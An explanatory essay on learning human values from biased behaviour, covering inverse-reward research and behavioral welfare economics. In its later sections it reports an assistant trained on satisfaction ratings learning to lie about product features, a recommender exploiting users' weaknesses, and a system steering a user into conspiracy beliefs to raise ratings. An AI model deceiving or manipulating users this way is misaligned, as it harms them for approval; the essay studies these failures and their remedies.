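Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that infers both what people want and two kinds of mistake they make. One is false belief, such as thinking a closed restaurant is open. The other is hyperbolic discounting, a kind of impatience in which a delay of d days divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further away, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110, but switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

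The learner calculates how probable the observed actions would be for many possible people, who differ in their preferences, beliefs, impatience and tendency to act at random. In one scene, someone takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café but stops at a donut shop on the way instead. The learner infers that this person either acts very randomly or failed to foresee the temptation. If they were tempted, they must value the café more than the donuts, because they set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts when they got close.

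The hardest test had three scenes, in which a person chose donuts twice and the café once. A learner that ignores impatience infers that this person prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' learner gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. They had no true answer to check this against, so they showed the same scenes to 50 people, and 54% inferred a preference for the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so people may have been evenly divided, which makes this agreement weak evidence.

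Two other experiments give the learner more support. 120 people who already had evidence that the person liked the café rated temptation, or the effort to avoid it, as the best explanation. People without that evidence mostly suggested false beliefs or ordinary preferences, and the learner's top three explanations matched theirs.

These tests compare a learner's conclusions with the opinions of onlookers, so a learner could pass by making the same mistakes onlookers make about other people. Evans and colleagues name finding a different standard as a priority. Their model also treats the preference a person has before discounting as the real one, so the plan to eat at the café counts as what the person wants and stopping for donuts counts as a lapse.

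### What a mistake can reveal

Someone who walks straight to the café shows only that they value it more than the donut shop, while someone who gives in at the donut shop also shows that there is a limit to how much more they value the café.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that biased behavior often reveals more about a person's reward function than rational behavior does, if the learner knows the bias. They simulated people, because experimenters can't assign a bias to a real person or look up that person's reward function. They altered the usual calculation of the best action in eight ways, each representing a bias such as optimism, a short planning horizon or loss aversion. In small random environments, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which behavior was more informative about the reward than perfectly rational behavior.

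A driving simulation shows why. The learner had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had, and it knew how many steps ahead the driver planned. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four. The learner gave the right reward function a probability of about 25%, which is no better than guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. For them, the probability rose to about 50%. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the published scores.)

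When the learner misunderstood people's bias and treated them as rational apart from random noise, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behavior completely. For example, a person who can't plan far ahead may head for a small reward because a larger one is too distant for them to consider. The learner then infers that the two rewards are worth about the same.

The learner often did better than this when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. That is encouraging because engineers may know that people are impatient without knowing how impatient. But each simulated person had one bias from a short list, while real people have many at once. The researchers also measured success against a reward function they had written themselves, and nobody has written one down for real people.

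### Learning the bias from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to have a neural network learn the planner, the process that turns a person's goals into actions, because no list of biases is complete. They imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A program that attributed the missed deadline to impatience might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and could then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

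Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that the network can't do this without some assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that people plan in the same way across similar tasks, and then tried two ways of getting further:

- **Known rewards:** the network learns the planner from tasks where the researchers know what the person wants, and uses it to infer what they want in other tasks.
- **Nearly rational people:** the network starts by imitating a rational planner. Training then adjusts the planner and the inferred rewards together to fit the person's behavior.

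Twelve kinds of simulated people moved around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. After the learner inferred the rewards, the researchers planned the best route for those rewards and measured how much real reward it collected. The version with known rewards collected 89.5% of the maximum on average, and the version that started out rational collected 86.4%. Networks that assumed a fixed planner did worse, collecting 79.7% when they assumed noisy rationality and 67.0% when they assumed perfect rationality.

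However, a neural network is an inaccurate planner. When the person was perfectly rational, an exact calculation led to 98.1% of the maximum reward, while the learned planners led to 86–89%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases.

In the detailed results, the exact planner usually did better than the learned ones when people acted without random noise, even if those people were biased. But with people who were rational apart from noise, it collected only 8.7% of the maximum, compared with 91.4% for the version with known rewards. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have avoided this drop.

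The experiment also tested Christiano's claim that a more accurate model of behavior is not necessarily a better guide to what people want. The table shows the results for a perfectly rational person.

| Planner used by the learner | Actions predicted correctly | Share of possible reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Network that started out rational | 63.6% | 88.5% |
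| Exact calculation | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The network trained from scratch best predicted what the person would do but was almost useless for finding out what they wanted. Nothing in its training favored the right division between planner and reward. The exact calculation's low prediction score is partly misleading, because several moves are often equally good and a learner can easily predict one the person didn't choose.

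### Fitting the rationality parameter

A simpler approach is to keep the standard model of choice and find a better value for β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, 2022) give people a goal and ask them to pursue it. Since the researchers know the goal, they can find the β that best fits people's choices. They then use this β to infer goals they don't know.

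In simulations, the fitted β usually led to better decisions than β = 1 when people were shortsighted or cared mainly about the most intense moments of an experience. Fitting β made little difference when people were too optimistic. A learner with the correct model of the bias often did much better than one using either value of β.

Seven people then tried a version with slippery controls. Fitting β helped when they demonstrated routes, which the controls made difficult. It made little difference when they compared two routes, because they did this almost perfectly.

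Ghosal and colleagues also explain why it is safer to guess β too low than too high. Under the standard model, the probability that someone picks an option worth 2 points less than the best one is at most e^(−2β), which is 14% at β = 1 and 0.2% at β = 3. At β = 3, one such mistake makes the learner nearly rule out the person's real reward function. If the person never makes mistakes, a low β does less damage, because their real reward function still fits the data as well as any other.

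### A separate β for every comparison

Lowering β for everyone doesn't correct the answers about Linda, and even widens the lead of the wrong one. Horter and colleagues therefore set β separately for each comparison:

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that a bias affected the choice. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to 0.5, and k determines how sharply β falls. In the larger of two experiments, θ was 0.40 and k was 30. A choice with D = 0.30 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.50 gets 0.05.

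Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions designed to trigger biases. BRU has 205 questions about eight biases, including the one in the Linda problem. CogBias has about 29,000 questions about 29 biases. Each question became a choice between a correct answer and a biased one.

The researchers created the comparisons themselves instead of asking people to choose between answers. For each question, three comparisons favored the biased answer and one favored the correct answer. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained a small language model, Mistral 7B, to give answers that the reward model scored highly. The table shows how often the language model answered new questions correctly.

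| Training | BRU | CogBias |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 41% | 42.4% |
| β = 1 for every comparison | 10% | 1.8% |
| Separate β for each comparison | 49.2% | 67.6% |

With a fixed β, the language model learned to give the biased answer nearly every time on CogBias. Using separate β values prevented this and made the model more accurate than before training. On BRU, which had only 21 test questions, the improvement over the untrained model could be due to chance. Guessing would get about half the questions right, so an accuracy of 67.6% is a real but limited success. Accuracy fell to 53.5% when biased comparisons outnumbered correct ones by five to one.

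### Why a low β treats bias as noise

A β of 0.05 describes someone who chooses almost at random, but people who fall for the Linda problem don't choose that way. Lowering β reduces how much their choices affect the reward model, but it adds no information about what they would have chosen without the bias.

The method works because it gives correct choices more influence. If the three biased comparisons get a β of 0.05 and the correct one gets 0.95, the best-fitting scores put the correct answer about 2.5 points ahead. If all four comparisons get the same β, the biased answer leads instead, by 1.1 points at β = 1 and by 11 points at β = 0.1.

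At these values, the correct answer stays ahead as long as there are fewer than 19 biased choices for each correct one. If everyone chooses the biased answer, the reward model still learns to favor it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite evidence that neural networks in other kinds of training also often cope well with random label errors but don't remove errors that lean one way.

In one of Horter and colleagues' tests on BRU, the model's accuracy depended heavily on recognizing the correct choices. The model got 54.6% of the questions right when they set β by the answer someone had chosen, and 9.4% when they set it by whether the question was likely to cause a bias, regardless of the answer.

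The detector therefore has to be accurate. On CogBias, it distinguished the biased answer from the correct one more than 85% of the time for 21 biases, and for each of these the final model was at least 80 points more accurate than with a fixed β. For the four biases where the detector's accuracy was close to chance, the gain was at most 1 point.

For some biases, the detector also tended to swap the two answers. The researchers used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse its output, so the method needs some correct answers in advance. These exist for probability questions, but not for questions like how warmly a chatbot should reply to someone who is grieving.

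*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to train against a bias instead of ignoring the judgments it affects. Like the penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues proposed, the method changes the reward. It first identifies a superficial feature that raises a reward model's scores, such as a confident tone. It then keeps the answer that people preferred and rewrites the rejected answer to include the feature. Retraining on these pairs teaches the reward model to score the preferred answer higher even when the rejected one sounds confident.

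The method assumes that people originally preferred the better answer. If they chose a confident falsehood over a cautious truth, it would rewrite the truth to sound confident and still train the reward model to prefer the falsehood.

### Asking people after they know the outcome

It may be easier to prevent some errors than to correct them later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping assistant that knows the features of every product, while the customer has to ask about them. When training rewarded customers' satisfaction at the end of the conversation, the assistant learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution, and customers were happy until they found out the claims were false.

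In the alternative method, another model simulates what happens after the customer decides, and the judge sees the result before giving a rating. The assistant's false claim may still persuade the simulated customer to buy the television, but the judge then sees that the television lacks 8K resolution, so lying no longer improves the assistant's rating.

A language model played the judge during training. Liang and colleagues then tested the finished assistants with 200 people, who each had a requirement and decided whether to buy a product. They scored the actual value of each decision as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement, and up to 1 for buying one that did, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable product.

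| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two assistants at first, so a company that collected only immediate ratings couldn't have told which was better. The evidence for this correction is stronger than for most of the others, because real people used the systems and the researchers could check whether each product met the requirement.

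In tests with simulated customers, training on immediate ratings gave an average value of −0.71. Training with a large simulator raised this to 0.18, and using the assistant's own small model as the simulator worked nearly as well, raising it to 0.12. But it's much easier to simulate whether a television meets a requirement than to simulate the effects of career advice. Liang and colleagues accept that situations with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

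The simulation also has to run for long enough. If it covers N steps, the part it leaves out can change the difference in value between two options by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is how much a reward counts after one step of delay. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the limit is 9 when the judge sees nothing beyond the starting point. It falls to 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.1 after 40.

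This approach suits errors that come from missing information, as when Williams and colleagues' simulated users couldn't see that a booking had failed. It helps less with illusions that persist after people learn the facts. Ratings given after the event can also be wrong, as in Wentworth's theme park example.

### Changing whose judgments people see

Biases can also grow when people see one another's judgments. In *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, Hardy, Thompson and colleagues showed people 100 blue and green dots for one second and asked which color was more common. People earned a bonus for correct answers. Some also earned money for every dot of one color, whatever they answered, and this made them more likely to see that color as the majority.

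People with this extra payment chose the color they were paid for 56.2% of the time when they judged alone. When they saw the answers of an earlier group with the same kind of payment, this rose to 61.8%. But their accuracy also improved, from 60.8% to 64.6%, so hiding other people's answers would have removed useful information too.

Hardy and colleagues instead changed which answers people saw. They gave each answer a weight:

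weight = probability of the answer in a target population / probability that this person would give it

Suppose someone paid for green would call a certain picture green 70% of the time, but the target population would do so 50% of the time. This person's "green" answers get a weight of 0.71, and their "blue" answers get 1.67. The next group sees a sample drawn according to these weights, so answers that go against a person's leaning appear more often.

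In a second experiment, with 2,464 people, everyone in a network earned money for the same color. People chose that color 54.0% of the time when answering alone, 56.7% when they saw ordinary answers and 54.5% when they saw the reweighted ones. Their accuracy in those three conditions was 57.4%, 63.0% and 62.1%. Reweighting therefore removed most of the added bias and kept most of the added accuracy. It also worked in a third experiment, in which the most biased people's answers spread more widely.

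The method doesn't require known right answers, which would make it useful for questions that have none. It does require a target population, which was balanced here because people in half of the networks earned money for blue and people in the other half for green. It can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes, such as the Müller-Lyer illusion. Developers might use similar weights to balance groups of annotators, but Hardy and colleagues tested only what people showed to other people.

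### A system that knows people's weaknesses

A model of human error can also help a system take advantage of people. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that it is more dangerous for an AI system to know people's irrationalities than their values. A system that knows only their irrationalities can achieve its goals without offering them anything, whereas one that knows only their values has to offer them some of what they value.

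They illustrate this with a simulated service that recommends one of 1,000 videos each day. Five features of a video concern what the user enjoys, and five concern tricks that keep the user watching, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user finishes the video is

e^(−a − b)

where a is the squared distance between the video and the user's tastes, and b is the squared distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The user gets a value of 10 − 100a from watching, compared with 0 for doing something else.

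Suppose one video has a = 0.13 and b = 0.13. The user will finish it 77% of the time and lose 3 points by watching. Another has a = 0.04 and b = 0.74. The user will finish it only 46% of the time but gain 6 points by watching. A system that maximizes the completion rate picks the first.

In the simulation, users watched 77% of videos to the end when the system had information about both their tastes and their weaknesses, and they ended up with an average value of about −2.4. With a system that always chose the video users would like best, they watched about 46% to the end and averaged about +3. Among the systems built to maximize viewing, the one that started with information only about users' tastes did the least harm, and the one that started with information only about their weaknesses was worse at first.

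This warning applies most directly to the learners built by Evans and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues. A system that knows someone will give in at the donut shop can plan a route that avoids it, or it can help the shop place a sign to tempt them. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that AI systems should learn values directly instead of learning biases and using them to infer values.

The simulation gives more support for choosing the right goal than for keeping a system ignorant. As they observed the user, all the systems that maximized viewing moved toward the same harmful recommendations, regardless of what they knew at the start. The result also depends on the model's assumption that users gain nothing from the features that exploit their weaknesses.

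Developers may not be able to keep knowledge of human error out of a value learner. A system that learns values from behavior needs some assumption about how people make mistakes, and if developers ask people what they value instead, the answers may also be biased. Large language models have also already learned a lot about human error. In Horter and colleagues' smaller experiment, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking distinguished the biased answer from the correct one in 98% of pairs without special training.

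Developers can limit the information a system has about each user. Horter and colleagues' detector only helps prepare training data and doesn't need to identify who made each choice. A profile of one person's weaknesses is riskier, especially in a system that talks to that person and is rewarded for their approval, like the one Williams and colleagues trained.

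## When it is justified to correct a person's judgment

A detour around the donut shop helps a person if stopping there would be a lapse, but if they simply like donuts, it takes away something they want.

Economists run into the same problem when they ask whether a policy makes people better off. They have traditionally assumed that whatever a person chooses is better for them, an approach called revealed preference. This gives contradictory answers when someone picks cake from one menu and fruit from another that lists the same foods in a different order. Behavioral welfare economics tries to work out what is good for people whose choices vary in this way. Its methods could help a value learner correct a judgment without imposing somebody else's values, but critics doubt that there is always a right answer.

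### Which choices count as evidence

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep choice as the standard but rely only on choices that don't conflict. They describe each choice by the set of options X and an ancillary condition d. This is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but shouldn't matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf, such as the default option or the way a menu presents the food. Their criterion is:

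x is better than y if, in every situation (X, d) in G where both are available, the person never chooses y

G is the set of choices that count as evidence. Suppose someone picks strawberry jam whenever there is one other flavor, but takes no jam when there are thirty. If G includes both kinds of choice, the criterion doesn't rank strawberry jam above or below no jam.

Bernheim and Rangel accept such gaps. They prove that the ranking never goes in a circle, so no series of "improvements" can lead a person back to where they started. They also prove that any other ranking that never overrules a choice in G leaves at least as many gaps.

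Removing choices from G can fill some of the gaps. Bernheim and Rangel would remove those in which the person misperceived the options. In their example, someone chooses x after hearing a description of the options, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room is dark, or an eye doctor certifies that the person is blind, the choice of x is the better guide. We can conclude this without deciding whether x is better than y.

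In this framework, a choice is a mistake if it conflicts with what the person chooses under better conditions. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although traffic comes from the right. Their choice doesn't mean they want to risk being hit. Bernheim and Rangel treat some choices about drugs similarly. They cite evidence that repeated use disrupts a brain system that forecasts rewards, and that the disruption occurs around cues associated with the drug. They would disregard choices made around those cues and look at choices made elsewhere, such as advance commitments.

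A customer might pick the 90 cm line with fins by eye but the plain 100 cm line after measuring both. If the customer wants a long line, they misperceived the options when choosing by eye, and only the choice made with the tape measure should count. But the sign painter, who wants a line that looks long, perceived the options correctly by eye. So an analyst has to decide whether the options are lengths or appearances before applying the criterion. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that different analysts may decide this differently.

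A system can't determine which of a person's conflicting choices to follow just by asking them. Someone might choose fruit for tomorrow but switch to cake when tomorrow comes. If the system asks today which choice it should respect, they answer from the same distance at which fruit looked better, so their answer can't show that distance improves judgment. Asking which answer to trust raises the same question again. Following the person's most frequent choice doesn't work either, because they may choose well only in a rare situation that presents the facts clearly.

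### What a bet can reveal

Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, look for mistakes in behavior itself. Suppose someone has just watched a fair coin land heads six times and can bet on the next flip. A correct bet on heads has a 55% chance of winning $1, and a correct bet on tails has a 45% chance.

With a fair coin, the bet on heads wins 27.5% of the time and the bet on tails wins 22.5%. Someone who thinks tails has probability p should bet on tails only if

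0.45p > 0.55(1 − p), or p > 0.55

Betting on tails therefore shows that a person believes tails is more than 55% likely. This is the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails is "due" after a run of heads. The inference assumes only that the person would rather win a dollar than not and doesn't otherwise care how the coin lands.

Knowing about a person's mistake can reveal what they want. For example, someone may wrongly believe that a run of heads or tails makes the opposite result more likely on the next coin flip. After six heads, they ask for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, they ask for the reverse. These choices look arbitrary to an observer who doesn't know about the mistake, but both times the person asks for blueberries on the outcome they think more likely, so they prefer blueberries.

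The same method can show that people misjudge their own future behavior. A hungry person may bet on ordering a full meal later, and a person who has just eaten may bet on ordering an appetizer. If their choice depends only on how hungry they are when they order, some of these bets are mistakes.

Köszegi and Rabin admit that they rely on assumptions no behavior could test, but they argue that ordinary economics does too. Someone who always picks cake over a painful death might, as far as their choices can show, be happiest if someone imposed the death without asking. Offering them a choice can't rule this out, because it concerns what they want when they have no choice. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, Köszegi and Rabin conclude that choices can't show what people want without some assumptions, and they suggest ones that hardly anyone would dispute.

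This works well for beliefs that can be checked against facts, but there would be no way to settle a bet on whether cake is really better than fruit.

### Preferences behind a default

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to estimate what a group wants when its choices depend on presentation. In their example, a company wants to use its customers' data for advertising. If customers have to opt in, 40% allow it. If they have to opt out, 65% allow it. The calculation has four steps:

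1. The 40% who opt in went against the default, which was to keep their data private. Assume that a default never drives anyone away from itself. These customers would then also allow the use of their data if that were the default.
2. By the same reasoning, the 35% who opt out would refuse under either policy.
3. That makes 75% who choose consistently. The other 25% go along with whichever default the company sets.
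4. Of the consistent customers, 40/75, or about 53%, want to allow it.

The company can apply the two policies to different customers instead of observing the same person under both, as long as the policy each customer gets has nothing to do with what that customer wants.

The preferences of the 25% who follow the default are harder to interpret. If none of them want to share their data, support among all customers is 40%, and if all of them do, it is 65%. Assuming they support sharing at the same rate as the other customers gives 53%, but people who follow defaults may want different things from people who don't.

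One way to find out is to make the choice easier without changing what anyone wants, perhaps by simplifying the privacy controls. In Goldin and Reck's continuation of the example, 45% of customers then share their data under opt-in and 50% under opt-out. Another 20% of customers now choose consistently, and a quarter of them want to share their data. Support among all customers must be between 45 and 50%, so the earlier estimate of 53% was too high.

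Goldin and Reck also analyzed data from a company that changed its pension plan. When employees had to sign up, 49% joined, and when enrollment was automatic, 86% stayed in. About 63% of employees weren't affected by the default, and 78% of those wanted the pension. If people who follow the default want the same things as colleagues of the same age, pay, sex and race, an estimated 75% of the whole workforce wants the pension. The estimate is 69% in a model where people follow the default because they have little at stake. Either way, most employees seem to want the pension.

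Developers could try something similar by showing half the raters a version in which answer A sounds confident and the other half a version in which answer B does. They would still miss any error that occurs in both versions. Goldin and Reck warn that their method would treat such an error as a genuine preference. For example, it would treat people who always pick the line with fins as wanting fins, even if researchers swapped the lines' positions. The method also estimates how many people want something but does not identify them, so it is less useful to a system that advises one person.

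### Whether there is anything to recover

Goldin and Reck's calculation assumes that even people who follow the default have an underlying preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that this is generally true. They argue that behavioral welfare economists treat a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Correcting a mistake then means working out what the inner agent would have chosen, but psychology gives no reason to think that this agent exists.

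In one of their examples, an experiment, students who had received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Being told that one owns a mug is hardly a good reason to value it twice as much. But this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They suppose he has unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control, so he now knows exactly how each food would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. He still has to decide how much his health matters compared with enjoying his lunch, and perfect reasoning may not settle that. If it doesn't, he can choose whatever is in front because it is in front, without making a mistake in reasoning.

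Even a careful correction can be arbitrary. The statistician Leonard Savage considered two choices between gambles, which he pictured as lotteries with 100 tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, but Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Savage did too, although this pattern broke his own rules for rational choice. Tickets 12–100 pay the same in Gambles 1 and 2, and the same in Gambles 3 and 4, so they give no reason to prefer either gamble in a pair. The remaining tickets offer the same choice in both pairs. When Savage saw this, he switched to Gamble 3 and said that he had "corrected an error." Infante and colleagues don't object to the switch, but point out that he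 could also have become consistent by switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes tell what people really prefer without imagining an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets eating too much sugar, it seems fair to conclude that he would rather have the fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that Joe's regret also depends on the situation. In front of a mirror, he thinks about his waistline and regrets the cake, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. If asked which of these is his true self, Joe may again give a different answer in each place.

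This is also a problem for policies that aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves," a phrase from Thaler and Sunstein's book *Nudge*. Sugden gives the example of Thomas, whose choice depends on how someone presents the benefits and risks. If Thomas's view of what makes him better off also depends on the presentation, we can't use that view to decide which presentation to use.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer also objects to corrections, arguing that many supposed biases are sound rules of thumb that psychologists have judged by the wrong standard. Tversky and Kahneman's result about men in British Columbia fits this view, since the error became much rarer when they asked about numbers of men instead of percentages. Infante and colleagues describe a person who refuses every trade. No consistent set of preferences could explain this behavior, but nobody can cheat the person through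 a series of trades. Still, a rule that works well overall can fail in a particular case. For example, the visual system's expectation of slow movement fails with a faint pattern. A system with better information could correct that failure without treating the rule as irrational.

### How far the criticism goes

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Energy companies sometimes sell the same electricity under complicated price plans, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. We can reasonably assume that they would rather pay less, just as we can assume that the buyer of the bed frame needs rails of equal length.

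Bernheim and Rangel's criterion is less exposed to the criticism than methods that try to reconstruct a hidden preference, because it refers only to choices and leaves conflicts unresolved. Thoma (2020) argues that it withstands Sugden's objections if economists rethink why they measure welfare by choice. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) also answers Sugden and identifies limits in his alternative, which judges policies by the opportunities they give people. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* is less deferential to choice. It proposes that regulators normally respect well-informed and sufficiently unbiased choices that mainly affect the chooser, but it allows regulators to override even these for the sake of the chooser's welfare.

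There is also evidence that people recognize some of their own mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, and gave them an incentive to answer carefully. The participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, they could reconsider, and many changed their choices to fit the rule. They were correcting themselves by a standard they had already accepted. But as Savage's case shows, wanting to be consistent doesn't determine which choice to change.

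The criticism seems strongest for tastes and weakest for facts. Ghafouri and colleagues argued that some annotators form their preferences on the spot, so there may be no earlier preference to restore. A reward model must still score both answers. Infante and colleagues would allow economists to adjust conflicting choices to fit a model, as long as they don't claim to have discovered what people really wanted. A developer could likewise use the scores without claiming that they reveal what annotators really wanted. A system would then have little reason to override someone's choice because of a small difference between two scores.

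### Agreement about what counts as a mistake

As Armstrong and Mindermann noted, people often agree about when someone has made a mistake, so a learner could use those shared judgments as its normative assumptions. This would probably settle the cases of the coin and the two lines, but people disagree more about others. In Davey (2018), *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, the AI researcher Owain Evans describes someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. "Is this a bias, or your value of living for the moment?" Evans asks. The person's friends and the people they live with might disagree about the answer.

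*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should be aligned with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than with preferences. The people the system affects would negotiate those standards. People who disagree about the party might still agree that an assistant should remind its user of the promise once and then help with either plan. However, the negotiators can make errors of judgment too, so they would have to look for errors that most of them share.

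### Wants that a system can change

So far, the person's wants have varied with the situation, but the system hasn't been trying to change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes systems that can change what a person wants. In its model, the reward a person assigns to an action depends on their cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state.

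In one example, a system can show a user conspiracy theories. The user rates the first one −100, but seeing it turns the user into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one +100. After three steps, the ratings add up to +100. The same three steps are worth −300 by the user's original views. A system that maximizes ratings as they come in will choose to convert the user whenever the interaction lasts longer than two steps.

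Judging everything by the user's original views prevents this, but it causes problems if those views are bad for the user. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences at the start. If the client endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if the client would otherwise have come to question them.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing evaluations a system should follow. Some rewarded influence that people wouldn't want. Others were so cautious that in many situations the only acceptable action was to do nothing. The mathematics can't always distinguish good influence from bad, because the same numbers can describe a person drawn into conspiracy theories or a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them.

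They remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a general theory of whose wishes count. But their analysis weakens any argument that relies on a person's later approval, because if a system caused someone to want something, that want doesn't prove the system did the right thing.

### Four tests for a correction

The debate suggests four tests that a developer might apply before letting a system correct someone:

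- **Measurement:** there is a way to check the judgment that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.
- **Acceptance:** the person agrees with the correction once they have seen it.
- **Condition:** there is evidence that something distorted the judgment, and finding it doesn't require knowing which option the person chose.
- **Refusal:** the person can turn the correction down.

Unlike the other tests, refusal provides no evidence of a mistake. It limits the harm if the system wrongly identifies a mistake. The table applies the tests to five cases.

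| Case | Measurement | Acceptance | Condition | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bed-frame buyer misjudges a rail's length | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A viewer sees movement in a film | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes if optional |
| Someone goes to a concert only because they paid for it | Fails | Varies | Fails | Passes |
| Someone keeps smoking | Settles the health risk only | Varies with the situation | May pass | Depends on which request counts |
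| Someone prefers warm answers | Fails | Unreliable if the system encouraged it | Unclear | Passes if optional |

Correcting the buyer's judgment of the rail's length is easy to justify because a tape measure shows the error, the buyer wants to know about it, and anyone can see the misleading fins without asking which rail the buyer picked. The system can report the length and leave the decision to the buyer. A decorator who cares only about looks would not accept the correction, even though the measurement is the same.

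### An illusion people pay for

A film projector typically shows 24 still pictures a second, and viewers see continuous movement. Measurement confirms that nothing on the screen moves, and the cause of the illusion is easy to identify without asking viewers whether they liked the film. So a system that treated these two findings as enough to justify a correction could justify slowing the film until viewers saw one picture at a time.

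Film viewers would object to being shown a series of still pictures instead of motion. They already know that a film consists of still pictures, and they bought a ticket to see them move. A false appearance is a mistake only if the person was relying on it to be accurate. A referee who watches similar footage to see whether a ball crossed a line may well want the still pictures.

This is a reason for a value learner not to treat every illusion in its training data as an error to remove. It would have to learn what people use the picture for, which their ratings may not show.

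### Money that is already gone

Suppose someone has paid $80 for a concert ticket they can't resell. On the night they feel ill and would rather stay home, but they go because they don't want to waste the $80. Economists call the $80 a sunk cost because it is gone whatever the person does. A system could check whether they would go if the ticket had been free. If they wouldn't, the payment has changed their decision.

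No instrument can measure whether the evening is worth going out for. There is also no evidence of a distorting condition in Bernheim and Rangel's sense. The person knows what they paid and what staying home would be like, so nothing here resembles the dark room. Calling the payment a distortion assumes that past spending shouldn't affect a decision, which is the point in dispute.

Acceptance is more useful here. Some people would laugh and stay home when asked the question about a free ticket. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants reacted similarly to their own inconsistencies in choices between lotteries. Others would say that they hate waste or want to be the kind of person who follows through. For them, going to a concert they have paid for is a different option from going to a free one. A system that asks the question once and accepts the answer would serve both groups.

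### The smoker

The smoker Steinhardt and Evans described would keep smoking even if a treatment worked for everyone. Measurement can show what cigarettes do to his lungs. If he underestimates the risk, the kind of bet Köszegi and Rabin propose might reveal the mistake, and the system could give him the right figure. But it can't measure how many years of life he should be willing to give up for the pleasure of smoking.

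His acceptance may vary, as Joe's does. He might welcome help with quitting when he is at the doctor's office but resent it when he is at a bar. The condition test offers a way to choose between these answers. Bernheim and Rangel would discount the one he gives at the bar, surrounded by other smokers, based on their account of how drug cues affect the brain. If he still refused the treatment when well informed and away from any cues, their approach would support leaving him alone.

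The case for helping is strongest when a smoker repeatedly tries and fails to quit, throwing away cigarettes and then buying more. Even Infante and colleagues think it may be reasonable to describe such a person as having two conflicting systems in the mind. They are much more skeptical about applying that description to everyday inconsistencies.

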